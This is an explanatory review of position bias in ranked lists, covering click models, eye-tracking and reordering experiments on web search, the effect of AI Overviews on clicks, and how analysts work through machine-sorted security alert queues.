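# Position bias and the decline of attention down ranked lists: from web search to analysts' queues

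## What does it mean to say that position biases a reader?

Position bias is the effect of an item's place in an ordered list on whether a reader sees or chooses it, with the item's quality held fixed. In web search, people click the first result far more often than the results below it, partly because it comes first. Position bias may also affect people who work through other material sorted by a machine, such as security alerts, possible fingerprint matches or intelligence reports. If they give most of their attention to the top of the list, they may never properly examine an important item that was wrongly ranked low.

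In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims describe a search engine they ran for a large archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but when the fiftieth result was moved to first or second place, they clicked it more than 5% of the time. The fiftieth result was probably not usually better than the fifth. The users were mostly academic researchers, so familiarity with searching for papers did not remove the effect of position.

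### How a machine puts items in order

A ranking system scores every item and lists the items from highest score to lowest, with rank 1 at the top. In web search, the score depends on the query (the words the user typed), and the results page shows each item as a snippet with a title, a short extract and an address.

Security software uses much the same machinery. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe the system that orders security incidents for customers of Microsoft Defender. They adapted it from BM25, a formula that search engines use to match documents to the words of a query. An incident queue has no query, so the system breaks each incident into components instead: the detector that raised the alarm, the attack technique, whether a critical machine is involved. The score of an incident is a sum over its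 components:

score = Σ (rarity of the component × frequency of the component in the incident)

Rarity is the logarithm of (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of past incidents on record and n is the number that contain the component. A component that occurs in one incident in 100,000 therefore counts about five times as much as one that occurs in one incident in ten. The frequency term rises with repetition and then levels off. With Freitas and colleagues' settings, in an incident of average size, ten copies of a component count 2.5 times as much as one, and no number of copies can count more than three times as much. Repeated alerts from a noisy detector therefore add little weight. Security researchers can also multiply a component's rarity by a factor between 0.1 and 2, which they use mainly to reduce the weight of low-value components.

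Sorting items by score keeps their order but discards the gaps between the scores. A reader who sees only the order cannot tell whether the items at ranks 1 and 2 are almost tied or far apart.

The score estimates relevance, which is how well an item serves the reader's need, regardless of its position in the list. NIST's *Data* (2000), a page on which the American standards institute publishes relevance judgments for testing search systems, gives a practical test. A document is relevant if a person writing a report on the topic would use information from it. The judges answer only yes or no, and one useful passage is enough for a yes. In a queue, the need is usually different. A genuine security incident can still deserve a low place because it threatens little harm, so relevance there means something closer to "deserves attention soon".

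### Three reasons why the top item gets more clicks

A click is the act of opening an item from the list, and it depends on two earlier events. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, state the usual assumption: a reader clicks an item when he or she examines it and considers it relevant. Examination in this sense means only looking at the item in the list, and a glance counts. The chance that a reader looks at the item at rank k is the examination probability, written θ_k. If the judgement that follows depends on the item alone, then

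P(click) = θ_k × r

where r is the chance that a reader who looks at the item finds it relevant. This is the simplest click model, meaning a probability model of how rank and relevance together produce clicks. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, still treat it as foundational and build on it.

Here r measures how relevant an item looks from its snippet, which is all a reader can judge before opening it. Radlinski and Joachims point out that a poor document with a misleadingly attractive summary may draw more clicks than a better document with a dull one.

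If the item at rank 1 gets many more clicks than the item at rank 5, it may be because the first item is better. Ranking systems are meant to put better items higher, so a good ranking would produce more clicks at the top even if readers had no bias. More people may also see the first item, since eye-tracking studies, which record where on a page a person looks, find that attention falls toward the bottom. Or people may look at both items and judge the top one more favourably because it is at the top, a tendency researchers call trust bias.

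Position bias, in its broad sense, is the effect of an item's rank on a reader when relevance is held fixed. It includes both the greater visibility of highly ranked items and the greater trust readers place in them. Extra clicks that the top item gets because it is better are not a sign of bias. Usage varies. Vardasbi and colleagues list trust bias separately from position bias, as do Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, whereas Radlinski and Joachims use "presentation bias" for any choice that rests on position rather than relevance. The broad sense suits the study of queues, because an item loses out through its place whether the reader overlooks it or underrates it. The two problems probably need different remedies, though, because persuading people to look further down the list does little for an item they have already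 seen and marked down for its rank.

### An invented list of ten items

We cannot tell from raw click counts which of these reasons is at work. Suppose 1,000 people see the same ten items in the same order and may click as many as they like. Three different accounts of their behaviour each reproduce the counts exactly.

| Rank | Clicks | Quality: everyone looks at every item; share who find it relevant | Visibility: 40% of those who look find any item relevant; share who look | Trust: everyone looks and the items are equally good; share who judge the item relevant at this rank |
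|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 200 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 120 | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 4 | 80 | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 60 | 6% | 15% | 6% |
| 6 | 40 | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| 7 | 30 | 3% | 7.5% | 3% |
| 8 | 30 | 3% | 7.5% | 3% |
| 9 | 20 | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 20 | 2% | 5% | 2% |

The percentages for quality and trust are identical, but they have different causes. If quality explains the counts, the top item serves twenty times as many readers as the bottom one, and the order is right. If trust explains them, any of the ten items would persuade 40% of readers at rank 1 and only 2% at rank 10, and the difference is due to position. If visibility explains them, the ten items are equally good and 95% of readers never looked at the last one. Under either visibility or trust, shuffling the list at random would not make it any worse.

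Mixtures of these explanations fit as well. The 120 clicks at rank 3 are consistent with everyone looking and 12% approving, with 60% looking and 20% approving, or with 30% looking and 40% approving. Even a million readers would not settle the matter, because averaging over many clicks removes noise, as Vardasbi and colleagues observe, but not bias. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) prove the general point for a closely related model in *Unidentified and Confounded?*. When each item appears at only one rank, an analyst can shift any amount of credit between the item and its rank, separately at every rank, without changing the predicted clicks. The data provide no information about the split unless some item appears at more than one rank or similar items appear at different ranks.

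Swapping the first and last items can help test these explanations. If quality explained the clicks, the item moved up to rank 1 will still get 20 and the item moved to the bottom will still get 400. If visibility or trust explained them, the item now at rank 1 will get 400 and the item now at the bottom will get 20. A swap can thus reveal position bias, but in this example it can't show whether people overlooked the lower items or saw them and trusted the order. Telling those apart takes further evidence, such as a record of where people looked.

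Freitas and colleagues report that analysts inspected the incidents the new system put at the top more often than those that sorting by severity would have put there. They warn that this reflects both which incidents the system chose and where they appeared on the screen.

### What the reader of a queue decides

A machine-prioritized queue is a list of reports, alerts or leads that an algorithm has scored and sorted for people to work through, usually because more arrive than the people can handle. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates two stages for security alerts. A filter removes alerts that are very probably harmless, then a ranking orders the rest. A removed alert has no rank and no reader, so its loss is a separate problem from position bias. The order may also change during the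 day. The Microsoft system rescores an incident whenever a new alert joins it, so an incident can rise or sink while it waits.

The reader of such a queue has fewer choices than a web searcher because there is no query to improve. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) lists the points at which a searcher has to decide something: writing the query, scanning snippets, clicking, reading a document, assessing it and ending the session.

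A reader who works down a ranked list without a query still makes four decisions: whether to open each item, how long to study it, what to conclude, and when to stop.

The reader decides whether to open an item from the few details the queue shows, perhaps a title, a severity label and a score. Researchers use the term "information scent" for such cues, which people use to guess an item's value before opening it. Rank can affect both whether the reader sees the item's line at all and how promising it looks.

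Scrutiny is the time and care that the reader gives an item after opening it. *HESP* (2026), a paper on automating the investigation of alerts, illustrates how much scrutiny can affect the conclusion. An alert reports a jump in failed logins and errors on a web server. It looks like credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords in bulk, but an authorized security scan or an administration page left open to the internet could produce the same signs. Looking up the main source address may return "malicious", which fits three of the possible causes. Reading the administration page's configuration quickly confirms or rules out that explanation, but only an investigator who still has it in mind will think to check. A high rank could lead the analyst to dig deeper because the item seems important, or to accept the obvious explanation sooner because the machine seems to have reached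 it already.

A reader's conclusion is often a choice among a few options. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) reports an experiment in which security analysts marked each alert "Escalate", "Dismiss" or "Needs More Info". Rank biases this decision if an analyst would escalate an alert near the top of the queue but dismiss it near the bottom on the same evidence.

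A reader who stops partway down a list makes no decision about the items below. Ndichu and colleagues define the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which no analyst has made a decision. This rate should be kept separate from the share of alerts that analysts dismiss, because a supervisor can review a dismissal for errors but has no judgement to check if nobody reached the alert.

Click logs from web search mainly contain evidence about which results people open and where in the list they stop. They contain much less about how closely people examine each result and what they conclude from it, which is a large part of an analyst's day.

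### One good answer, or every item that matters

How much harm position bias does depends on what the reader needs. Two standard measures, precision and recall, help to describe those needs, and both are defined in Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search retrieves. For a person working down a queue, recall is the share of the items that matter that the person finds. Suppose a queue holds 200 reports, 10 of which matter, and an analyst reads the top 50 and finds 7 of the 10. Precision among the reports read is 7 in 50, or 14%, and recall is 7 in 10, or 70%.

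Someone looking up a train time would be content with the first of those seven. The other six would probably repeat it, and missing the three left unread would not matter. Stanford NLP contrasts typical web users, who want a first page full of good results and have no interest in seeing every relevant document, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who want high recall and will put up with many useless items to get it. For the analyst, one of the three unread reports may be the warning that changes the assessment. The analyst can count the seven reports found but cannot calculate recall while working, because the total of ten includes reports that nobody has opened.

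The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require American intelligence agencies to draw on all available relevant information and to deliver their analysis in time for customers to act on it. An analyst with a long queue and a deadline therefore has to stop before reading everything, and a good ranking reduces how much relevant information the analyst misses.

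Professionals don't always need every relevant document. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a patent examiner, who can reject an application after finding one earlier document that describes the invention. A researcher comparing two medical treatments across all the published trials has a harder decision about when to stop, because the next trial might change the result. How much someone needs to read depends on the decision the reading has to support, which their job title only roughly indicates.

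The reader's purpose may affect how strong the bias is as well as how much harm it does. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found in web click data that the strength of position bias tends to vary with the kind of information people are looking for. An examination probability measured on people who wanted one quick answer may therefore be a poor estimate for people trying to find every relevant result.

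## How fast does attention fall down a page of results?

On a plain page of ten web results, people spend about 31% of their viewing time on the first result and about 1% on the tenth. The first three together take roughly two thirds. Wu and colleagues measured these shares in a 2020 experiment, and *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) used them as a baseline for judging how people read newer search pages.

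Attention declines unevenly down a page of results. In early eye-tracking work, people looked at the first two results about equally often and at lower ones less and less, with a marked drop at the bottom edge of the screen. Google has since added advertisements, boxes of related questions and AI-written summaries to its pages, so the attention curves from those early studies now mostly show how people read a bare list of links. The researchers kept the search engine's order, so the curves cannot separate the effect of rank from that of relevance.

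### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker films the eye and calculates where on the screen a person is looking from the positions of the pupil and of a reflection on the cornea. The eye crosses a page in quick jumps, called saccades, with pauses between them, called fixations. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reports that a fixation lasts about 200 to 300 milliseconds and a saccade 40 to 50. People take in most information during fixations, so researchers count a fixation as a look. Joachims and colleagues drew a zone around each search result and counted the result as viewed if at least one fixation fell inside it.

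This standard suits the examination probability θ_k but doesn't reliably show whether people read a result. *AdSight* (2025), a paper on predicting attention to advertisements, cites earlier work in which people did not read almost half of the results they fixated on, because they often skim a page's layout first. Eye trackers also miss some looks. Joachims and colleagues recorded no look at the first result for about 9% of the clicks on it, which they attributed to the equipment's accuracy and perhaps to peripheral vision.

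### Twenty-nine students and ten questions

Joachims and colleagues recruited 34 Cornell undergraduates and obtained usable eye-movement recordings from 29 of them. Each student answered the same ten questions by searching the live web, starting from Google and writing their own queries. Five questions required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five required finding a fact, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. Software removed all advertising from Google's results, so every student saw something close to a plain list of ten links. The students averaged 1.9 queries per question and 0.9 clicks per query.

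The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Visibility can't explain that gap, so either the first result was better or the students trusted Google's order. Joachims and colleagues then swapped and reversed the results for a second group of students to find out which.

Below the second result, attention fell quickly until rank 6 or 7, where it dropped again. Usually only the first five or six results were visible without scrolling. Ranks 6 to 10 received fairly equal attention, so an item's exact rank seemed to matter less once someone had scrolled. Attention fell sharply again after the tenth result, where the page ended.

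The order in which the students looked at the results fits this account. On average, they read from top to bottom. They reached the first two results within the second or third fixation but took much longer to reach the third result. They reached results 7 to 10 much later than the first six, apparently because they went over the visible results quite thoroughly before scrolling.

Granka, Joachims and Gay had already published a first account in *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search* (2004). They measured viewing time instead of the share of people who looked, and found the same near tie between ranks 1 and 2, followed by a sharp fall. Across 397 queries, the students took an average of 7.78 seconds to choose a result. Only one person clicked the seventh result, which often lay just below the edge of the screen. Granka and colleagues report 36 recruits and 26 usable recordings,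 but their counts of men and women add up to 34. Those counts and the average age match the later paper's, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, and their agreement is not a replication.

### What people had looked at before they clicked

Joachims and colleagues also recorded which results the students had looked at before each click. Each column of the table covers clicks on one rank.

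| Result looked at | Before a click on rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 90.6% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Rank 2 | 56.8% | 90.5% | 82.6% | 53.3% | 63.6% | 54.5% |
| Rank 3 | 30.2% | 47.6% | 95.7% | 80.0% | 81.8% | 45.5% |
| Rank 4 | 17.3% | 19.0% | 47.8% | 93.3% | 63.6% | 45.5% |
| Rank 5 | 8.6% | 14.3% | 21.7% | 53.3% | 100.0% | 72.7% |
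| Rank 6 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 33.3% | 18.2% | 81.8% |

When the students clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second 56.8% of the time and at the fifth only 8.6% of the time. So in about four cases in ten, they chose the top result with no recorded look at the one below it, and they rarely checked whether the fifth was better.

Students who clicked on lower results had looked at more results, though often not at every result above the one they chose. Before clicking the fifth result, they had looked at the third 81.8% of the time but at the first only 54.5%. A click on the fifth result is therefore weak evidence that the person considered and rejected the first four.

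For most ranks, students had looked at the result just below the one they clicked about half the time. The exception was at the edge of the screen, where students who clicked the fifth result had looked at the sixth only 18.2% of the time. That figure probably comes from very few clicks, since every percentage in the last two columns is a multiple of 1/11, which suggests about eleven clicks in each column. The figures for clicks on rank 1 are much more reliable.

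### What click logs can and cannot show

Eye-tracking studies usually observe a few dozen people in a laboratory, while search engines record the clicks of millions of people doing their own searches. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* used one month of a commercial search engine's log, with 2.03 million entries, 128,211 different queries and about 1.3 million documents. Researchers can use a log that large to compare kinds of queries, which is hardly possible with 29 students and ten questions.

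The log's 2.03 million entries cover only queries that people made between 1,000 and 100,000 times in the month, and only results that appeared at least 100 times at a given rank in the top ten and drew at least one click. These limits make each click rate more reliable, but they exclude results that nobody clicked, which are probably most common at low ranks. Averaging the remaining entries would probably make attention seem to fall more slowly than it does.

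Logs can also record the time of each click. *Foraging patterns in online searches* (2017) turned logs from Yahoo and the Chinese search engine Sogou into a series of click times and ranks for each search. Researchers can use these series to see whether people work down the list or jump back up, but not how long they spend on the list, because the time between two clicks includes time spent on the page they opened.

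A click log doesn't record what people looked at, so it can't separate results they rejected from results they never saw. Searches that end without any click are even less informative, because someone who reads ten snippets, finds the answer in one and leaves looks the same in the log as someone who reads nothing. These searches are now the majority. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found in American desktop browsing data that only 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to another site. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a commercial estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website.

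### The edge of the screen and the kind of question

The drop at rank 6 or 7 in the Cornell study depended on the height of the screen and of the results, so it does not occur at a fixed rank. In *AllSERP*, Edmonds (2026) found that results on more recent Google pages were 80 to 320 pixels tall. A screen 1,024 pixels tall could hold twelve of the shortest results or three of the tallest. An attention curve drawn by rank alone therefore mixes the effect of an item's rank with the effect of having to scroll to see it.

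Allawati and colleagues measured viewing above and below the bottom edge of the screen. On average, 44% of the page was visible without scrolling. Across ten tasks, participants each spent a total of about 340 seconds looking at the part above the edge and 82 seconds at the part below, a ratio of about four to one. Fixations lasted 232 milliseconds in both parts, so people looked at the lower part less often but not more briefly each time. But an AI summary at the top of these pages took most of the viewing time, so the screen edge explains only some of the difference. The participants used desktop computers, and the ratio could be quite different on a phone, where less of the page fits on the screen.

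The time people spend on results also depends on the question. The Cornell students took 5 to 6 seconds to choose a result on some questions and up to 11 on the most difficult. Allawati and colleagues grouped their tasks by the thinking required. Participants spent an average of 18.5 seconds on the ranked links when they had to understand a subject and 13.5 seconds when they only had to find a fact. Analysis tasks should have been the most demanding, but they averaged only 14.1 seconds. The three groups contained unequal numbers of tasks, so these figures are weak evidence for any rule about difficulty.

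### Pages that mix links with advertisements

Early models of search assumed that people read down a single column. *AdSight* argues that this no longer holds, because results pages now mix links with images, videos, extracted answers and elaborate advertisements.

Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) provide the best recent record of such pages in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*. They tracked the eye and mouse movements of 47 people at the University of Luxembourg on 2,776 Google pages. Each query combined the word "buy" with a product name. Participants imagined they wanted the product, looked at the page for up to a minute and clicked the item they would normally choose. The typical trial lasted 20 seconds and included 75 fixations.

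Edmonds later worked out the position of nearly everything on these pages to match each fixation and click to an advertisement, an ordinary link or some other element. Participants looked at 55% of the ordinary links. They clicked the first ordinary link 37.4% of the time, the highest rate for any link. When Edmonds also counted the advertisements in the main column, the topmost item drew a click less often (18.5% of the time) than the item below it (23.3%), probably because the topmost item was often an advertisement.

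Looks and clicks also differed in other ways. Participants looked at the strip of product advertisements on 99.7% of the pages that had one, but it received only 10% of all clicks. They looked at 44% of the boxes of related questions but clicked them only twice in the whole dataset. Edmonds warns that the strip is big and always near the top, so people could hardly avoid looking at it. Even so, an item can have an examination probability close to 1 and still attract few clicks if people don't want what it offers. These participants were shopping for an assigned product, and someone looking for a fact might use the related questions more.

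Researchers have long hoped to infer where people look from where they move the mouse, because websites can record cursor movements cheaply from millions of visitors. Latifzadeh and colleagues found an average distance of 373 pixels between cursor and gaze, which is more than the height of a tall search result. Part of that distance may be an error. Edmonds discovered that the recordings use a scale about 10% larger for cursor positions than for gaze, so a click low on the page seems to land lower than it did. After correcting for this, Edmonds still found a typical distance of 468 pixels around the moment of the final click, although in half the trials the person's gaze had come within 76 pixels of the clicked point during the preceding second and a half. People evidently look at what they are about to click and then look elsewhere. These distances make the cursor a poor guide to which result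 someone is looking at from moment to moment.

### AI summaries above the links

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that usually appear above the first link. In late 2025, Allawati and colleagues studied how 36 people in Melbourne looked at copies of Google pages with an AI Overview at the top. Each person completed ten search tasks. The table compares the participants' viewing time with earlier figures from Wu and colleagues, who tested a plain list and a list with one short answer above it.

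| Part of the page | Plain list | List below a direct answer | List below an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or summary | none | 50% | 59% |
| Rank 1 | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Rank 2 | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| Rank 3 | 16% | 5% | 4% |
| Rank 4 | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| Rank 5 | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Ranks 6 to 10 together | 14% | 8% | 7% |

With an AI Overview above it, the first link received about the same share of viewing time as the fourth or fifth link on a plain page. People still divided their time among the links in much the same way. Rank 1 took 9 of the 31 percentage points that went to links, or 29%, against 31% on the plain list. The numbers are rounded and come from different experiments with different people, so the close match may be partly chance. Still, it suggests that the summary took time from the whole list without much changing how people read down it.

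Participants spent 170 milliseconds per word on the summary and 34 on the ten links, which together had 2.8 times as many words, so length alone does not explain the attention the summary got. Being at the top of the page does not guarantee attention either. Allawati and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which advertisements appeared above the results and the first result still got the most attention. They suspect that their participants read the summary because it interested them. The participants also had less reason than ordinary searchers to go further down the page, since they could not change the query, and they could not follow the summary's sources because the copied pages left those links out.

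In everyday browsing, people click less often on results pages with AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, who had agreed to it, during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

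Differences between the searches could explain some of this gap. Google shows summaries more often for long queries and for questions, and a person with a simple question may not need a link. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues reanalysed the Pew data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), adjusting for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary was present. They do not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and the wording of a query is only a rough guide to what the person wanted.

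Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how AI Overviews affect clicks on other results. American volunteers installed a browser extension and used Google as usual for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews before they appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or were unsure. In searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on unpaid links per search and people who had it hidden made 0.61, so the Overview reduced these clicks by about 38%. With the Overview, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% without it. In searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as they should if the Overviews caused the difference. In the abstract of a July seminar, Agarwal (2026) put the reduction at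 39.8%.

The 38% reduction is a little smaller than the 47% gap in the Pew data, perhaps because part of Pew's gap came from the kinds of searches that trigger summaries. The absolute rates differ far more. On pages without a summary, Pew found a click on 15% of visits, while Agarwal and Sen found at least one click in about half of searches. Pew counted repeat visits to a page separately. It also identified the links on each page by repeating the search weeks later, so it would have missed clicks on links that had since disappeared. The relative drop is therefore more reliable than either click rate.

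The difference in clicks depended heavily on where the summary appeared. When it was at the very top, people who saw it made 0.32 clicks per search, and people for whom the extension hid it made 0.60. When it was lower on the page, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. However, Google chose the placement, and may put summaries at the top for searches that need fewer clicks anyway. Hiding a summary also moved the links below it up the page, so the experiment measured the combined effect of losing the answer and moving the links.

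The first result gained the most clicks when the summary disappeared, followed by the second and third. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that summaries mainly draw attention away from the most prominent links. But a summary that cut clicks by the same proportion at every rank would produce the same pattern, because those links get the most clicks to begin with.

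## Do people still pick the top result when the order is changed?

People still favour the top of a list when researchers secretly change its order. In one experiment, results in tenth place drew 2% of first clicks, but the same results drew 41% when they were shown first. Some people still choose the best result when it appears lower down, though. When researchers moved it from first place to eighth or tenth, the share of people who still chose it ranged from none to about half.

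By changing the order, experimenters can separate the effect of rank from that of relevance, which ordinary click logs mix together.

### One Cornell experiment in two papers

The best-known test comes from the Cornell group that had earlier tracked students' eye movements on unaltered Google pages. In a second round, Joachims and colleagues gave 22 more undergraduates the same ten questions and randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of Google. The normal version kept Google's order, the swapped version switched the first two results, and the reversed version reversed the whole page, so that the tenth result came first. A program between the students' browsers and Google made the changes as the pages loaded. The researchers asked the students afterwards whether they had suspected anything, and none had. Sixteen of the 22 produced usable eye recordings.

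*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports that students strongly favoured higher links even when the snippets there were less relevant. Other researchers often cite this paper as a separate finding, but it almost certainly describes the same experiment, so the two papers provide one piece of evidence. They appeared in the same month and share five authors. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) describes a study with 22 undergraduates, ten questions, a swap and a reversal. *Eye tracking and online search* (Lorigo, Haridasan and colleagues, 2008), a later review of the group's work, counts only two earlier experiments and refers readers to Pan and colleagues for part of the description.

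Joachims and colleagues measured relevance separately from position by showing the snippets in random order to judges who had not taken part in the experiment. The judges ranked the snippets by how likely each seemed to lead to the answer. When two judges each had a preference between two snippets, they agreed 82.5% of the time.

### Thirty-three clicks

The table counts how often students clicked the top two links, depending on which snippet the judges preferred.

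| Version | Snippet the judges preferred | Only the first link clicked | Only the second | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Normal | No preference | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Swapped | No preference | 11 | 3 | 0 | 36 |

On swapped pages where students clicked only one of the first two links, they chose the better link 15 times out of 16 (94%) when it was first and 7 times out of 17 (41%) when it was second. If only relevance mattered, they would have chosen it equally often in either position.

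Joachims and colleagues compared these counts with Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers. Students clicked exactly one of the two links on 33 of these pages, and on 22 of them they chose the better link. If the better link's position made no difference, those 22 choices would fall at random among the 33 pages, 16 of which had the better link first. The chance that at least 15 of the 22 would fall on those 16 pages is about 0.0017. Doubling it to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction gives the reported 0.003. On the normal pages, the better link got 19 clicks to the other's 1 when it came first and 2 to the other's 5 when it came second, which also gives 0.003.

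A sample this small can show that position mattered, but not how much. Students chose the worse first link over the better second one in 10 of 17 cases (59%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 82%. If three of those ten clicks had gone to the better link, the p-value would have been about 0.05.

The test also assumes that the 33 choices are independent, which they probably are not. With 22 students split among three versions, only about seven saw each one, and every student answered ten questions. One or two students who always clicked the top link could have made many of the ten clicks.

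Students also favored the first link on pages where the judges considered neither link more relevant. Counting both versions of these pages together, students clicked only the first link 20 times and only the second 4 times.

Google's ranking did not fully justify such a strong preference for the top result. Across the two versions, the judges preferred one of Google's top two results on 120 pages, and they preferred the one Google had put first on only 72 of those (60%).

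Joachims and colleagues attribute the students' choices to trust in the search engine. Some of the choices may be oversights, since students in the first round often clicked the first result without any recorded look at the second.

### A page turned upside down

The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal version and 4.03 in the reversed version. Reversal moves a result at rank k to rank 11 − k, so the average would have become 8.34 if students had clicked the same results wherever they appeared, and stayed at 2.66 if they had cared only about position. The actual increase was about a quarter of what it would have been if position had no effect.

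None of the students said they suspected anything, but they behaved as if something was wrong. They looked at lower-ranked results more often. According to The Cornell Daily Sun, they spent an average of 10.9 seconds looking over the snippets on reversed pages, compared with 6.5 seconds on normal pages and 5.8 on swapped ones. Pan and colleagues report that students with the degraded results examined them more closely but were still less successful.

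Joachims and colleagues also infer a "quality-of-context bias" from the reversed pages, meaning that clicks depend on the quality of the surrounding results as well as on the clicked result. The judges ranked the snippets on each page, with 1 as the most promising. The snippets that students clicked had an average judged rank of 2.10 on normal pages and 2.45 on reversed pages, so students settled for slightly worse results when the list was worse. On this view, a click shows only that a result looked better than its neighbours.

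The reversed pages are weak evidence for this bias because they contain the same ten results as the normal ones, and position bias alone would lower the quality of the clicks when the worst results come first. A cleaner test would keep a result at the same rank and change only the results around it.

### Moving the right answer down the page

In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) moved one result and left the others in order. Participants aged 18 to 50 completed twelve tasks using ready-made queries on MSN Search. Six tasks asked for a particular website and six for a piece of information. Each page had ten results, including a target that would complete the task, which the researchers placed at rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. Across participants, every task appeared with its target at every one of these ranks, so task difficulty cannot explain the differences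 between ranks.

Guan and Cutrell recruited 22 people and got usable recordings from 18. The table shows how many of the 18 looked at the right result and how many clicked it on their first visit to the results page.

| Rank of the right result | Website tasks: looked | Website tasks: clicked | Information tasks: looked | Information tasks: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14 | 17 | 16 |
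| 2 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Fewer people saw the right result as it moved down, which explains some of the lost clicks but not the drop at rank 2 in the information tasks. There, 17 people looked at the right result, the same number as at rank 1, but only 6 clicked it, compared with 16 at rank 1. At rank 4, 16 people looked at it and 3 clicked.

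These people spent about as long looking at the right result in information tasks as in website tasks, and often lingered on it before choosing something else, so they were not looking more hastily. Guan and Cutrell suggest that when people want information, they trust the search engine more or judge the top results less strictly.

Rank may also have the most influence when the snippet leaves the reader unsure. Someone looking for a company's homepage can often recognize it from the title and address, but someone looking for a fact usually has to open a page to find out whether the fact is there, and the top of the list is a natural place to begin.

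When the right result was at rank 4 or lower, participants clicked the first result 46% of the time. They did sense that something was missing, and looked at an average of 6.1 results when the right one was at rank 8, compared with 3.5 when it was at rank 1. They typed a new query without clicking anything 15% of the time in website tasks and 4% of the time in information tasks.

A wrong first click only delayed participants, since each task continued until they found the answer. Trying the top result first can be reasonable when a mistake takes only a few seconds to correct. The sample is also small. Each person contributed one task to each cell of the table, so a single different choice would change a percentage by almost six points.

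### Trust, or the first thing that will do

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth tested the full reversal with more participants in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (2008). They paid 30 science undergraduates in Dublin to answer 16 computing questions, such as who invented the Java programming language. The students thought they were using Google, but the site was a copy that returned stored results for queries an earlier group had typed. It showed some lists in Google's order and others in reverse.

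Google's top result received 70% of first clicks when it was listed first and 10% when it was listed last. Its tenth result received 41% when listed first and 2% when listed last. On a reversed page, then, the result that Google rated worst received about four times as many first clicks as the one it rated best. Position was not the only influence, though. The share of first clicks on first place fell by 29 percentage points when it held Google's tenth result, and the share on last place rose by 8 when it held the top result, so some students did search to the bottom.

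To check whether Google's higher-ranked results were better, Keane and colleagues asked 14 other students to rank results from a sample of the lists, shown in random order. Their average rankings followed Google's closely (r² = 0.91), but individual lists varied a good deal. A few had one outstanding result, while others had several good ones, so a student would lose little by taking the first good one.

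Keane and colleagues doubt that trust in Google is the main reason for the bias. They lean towards "satisficing", or taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. They cite earlier experiments by O'Brien and Keane, in which people favoured the top of a list even when the results appeared as plain text. People were also more likely to choose a highly relevant result when it came before many irrelevant ones than when other fairly relevant results came before it. A satisficer would behave this way, because they would stop at an earlier result if it was good enough.

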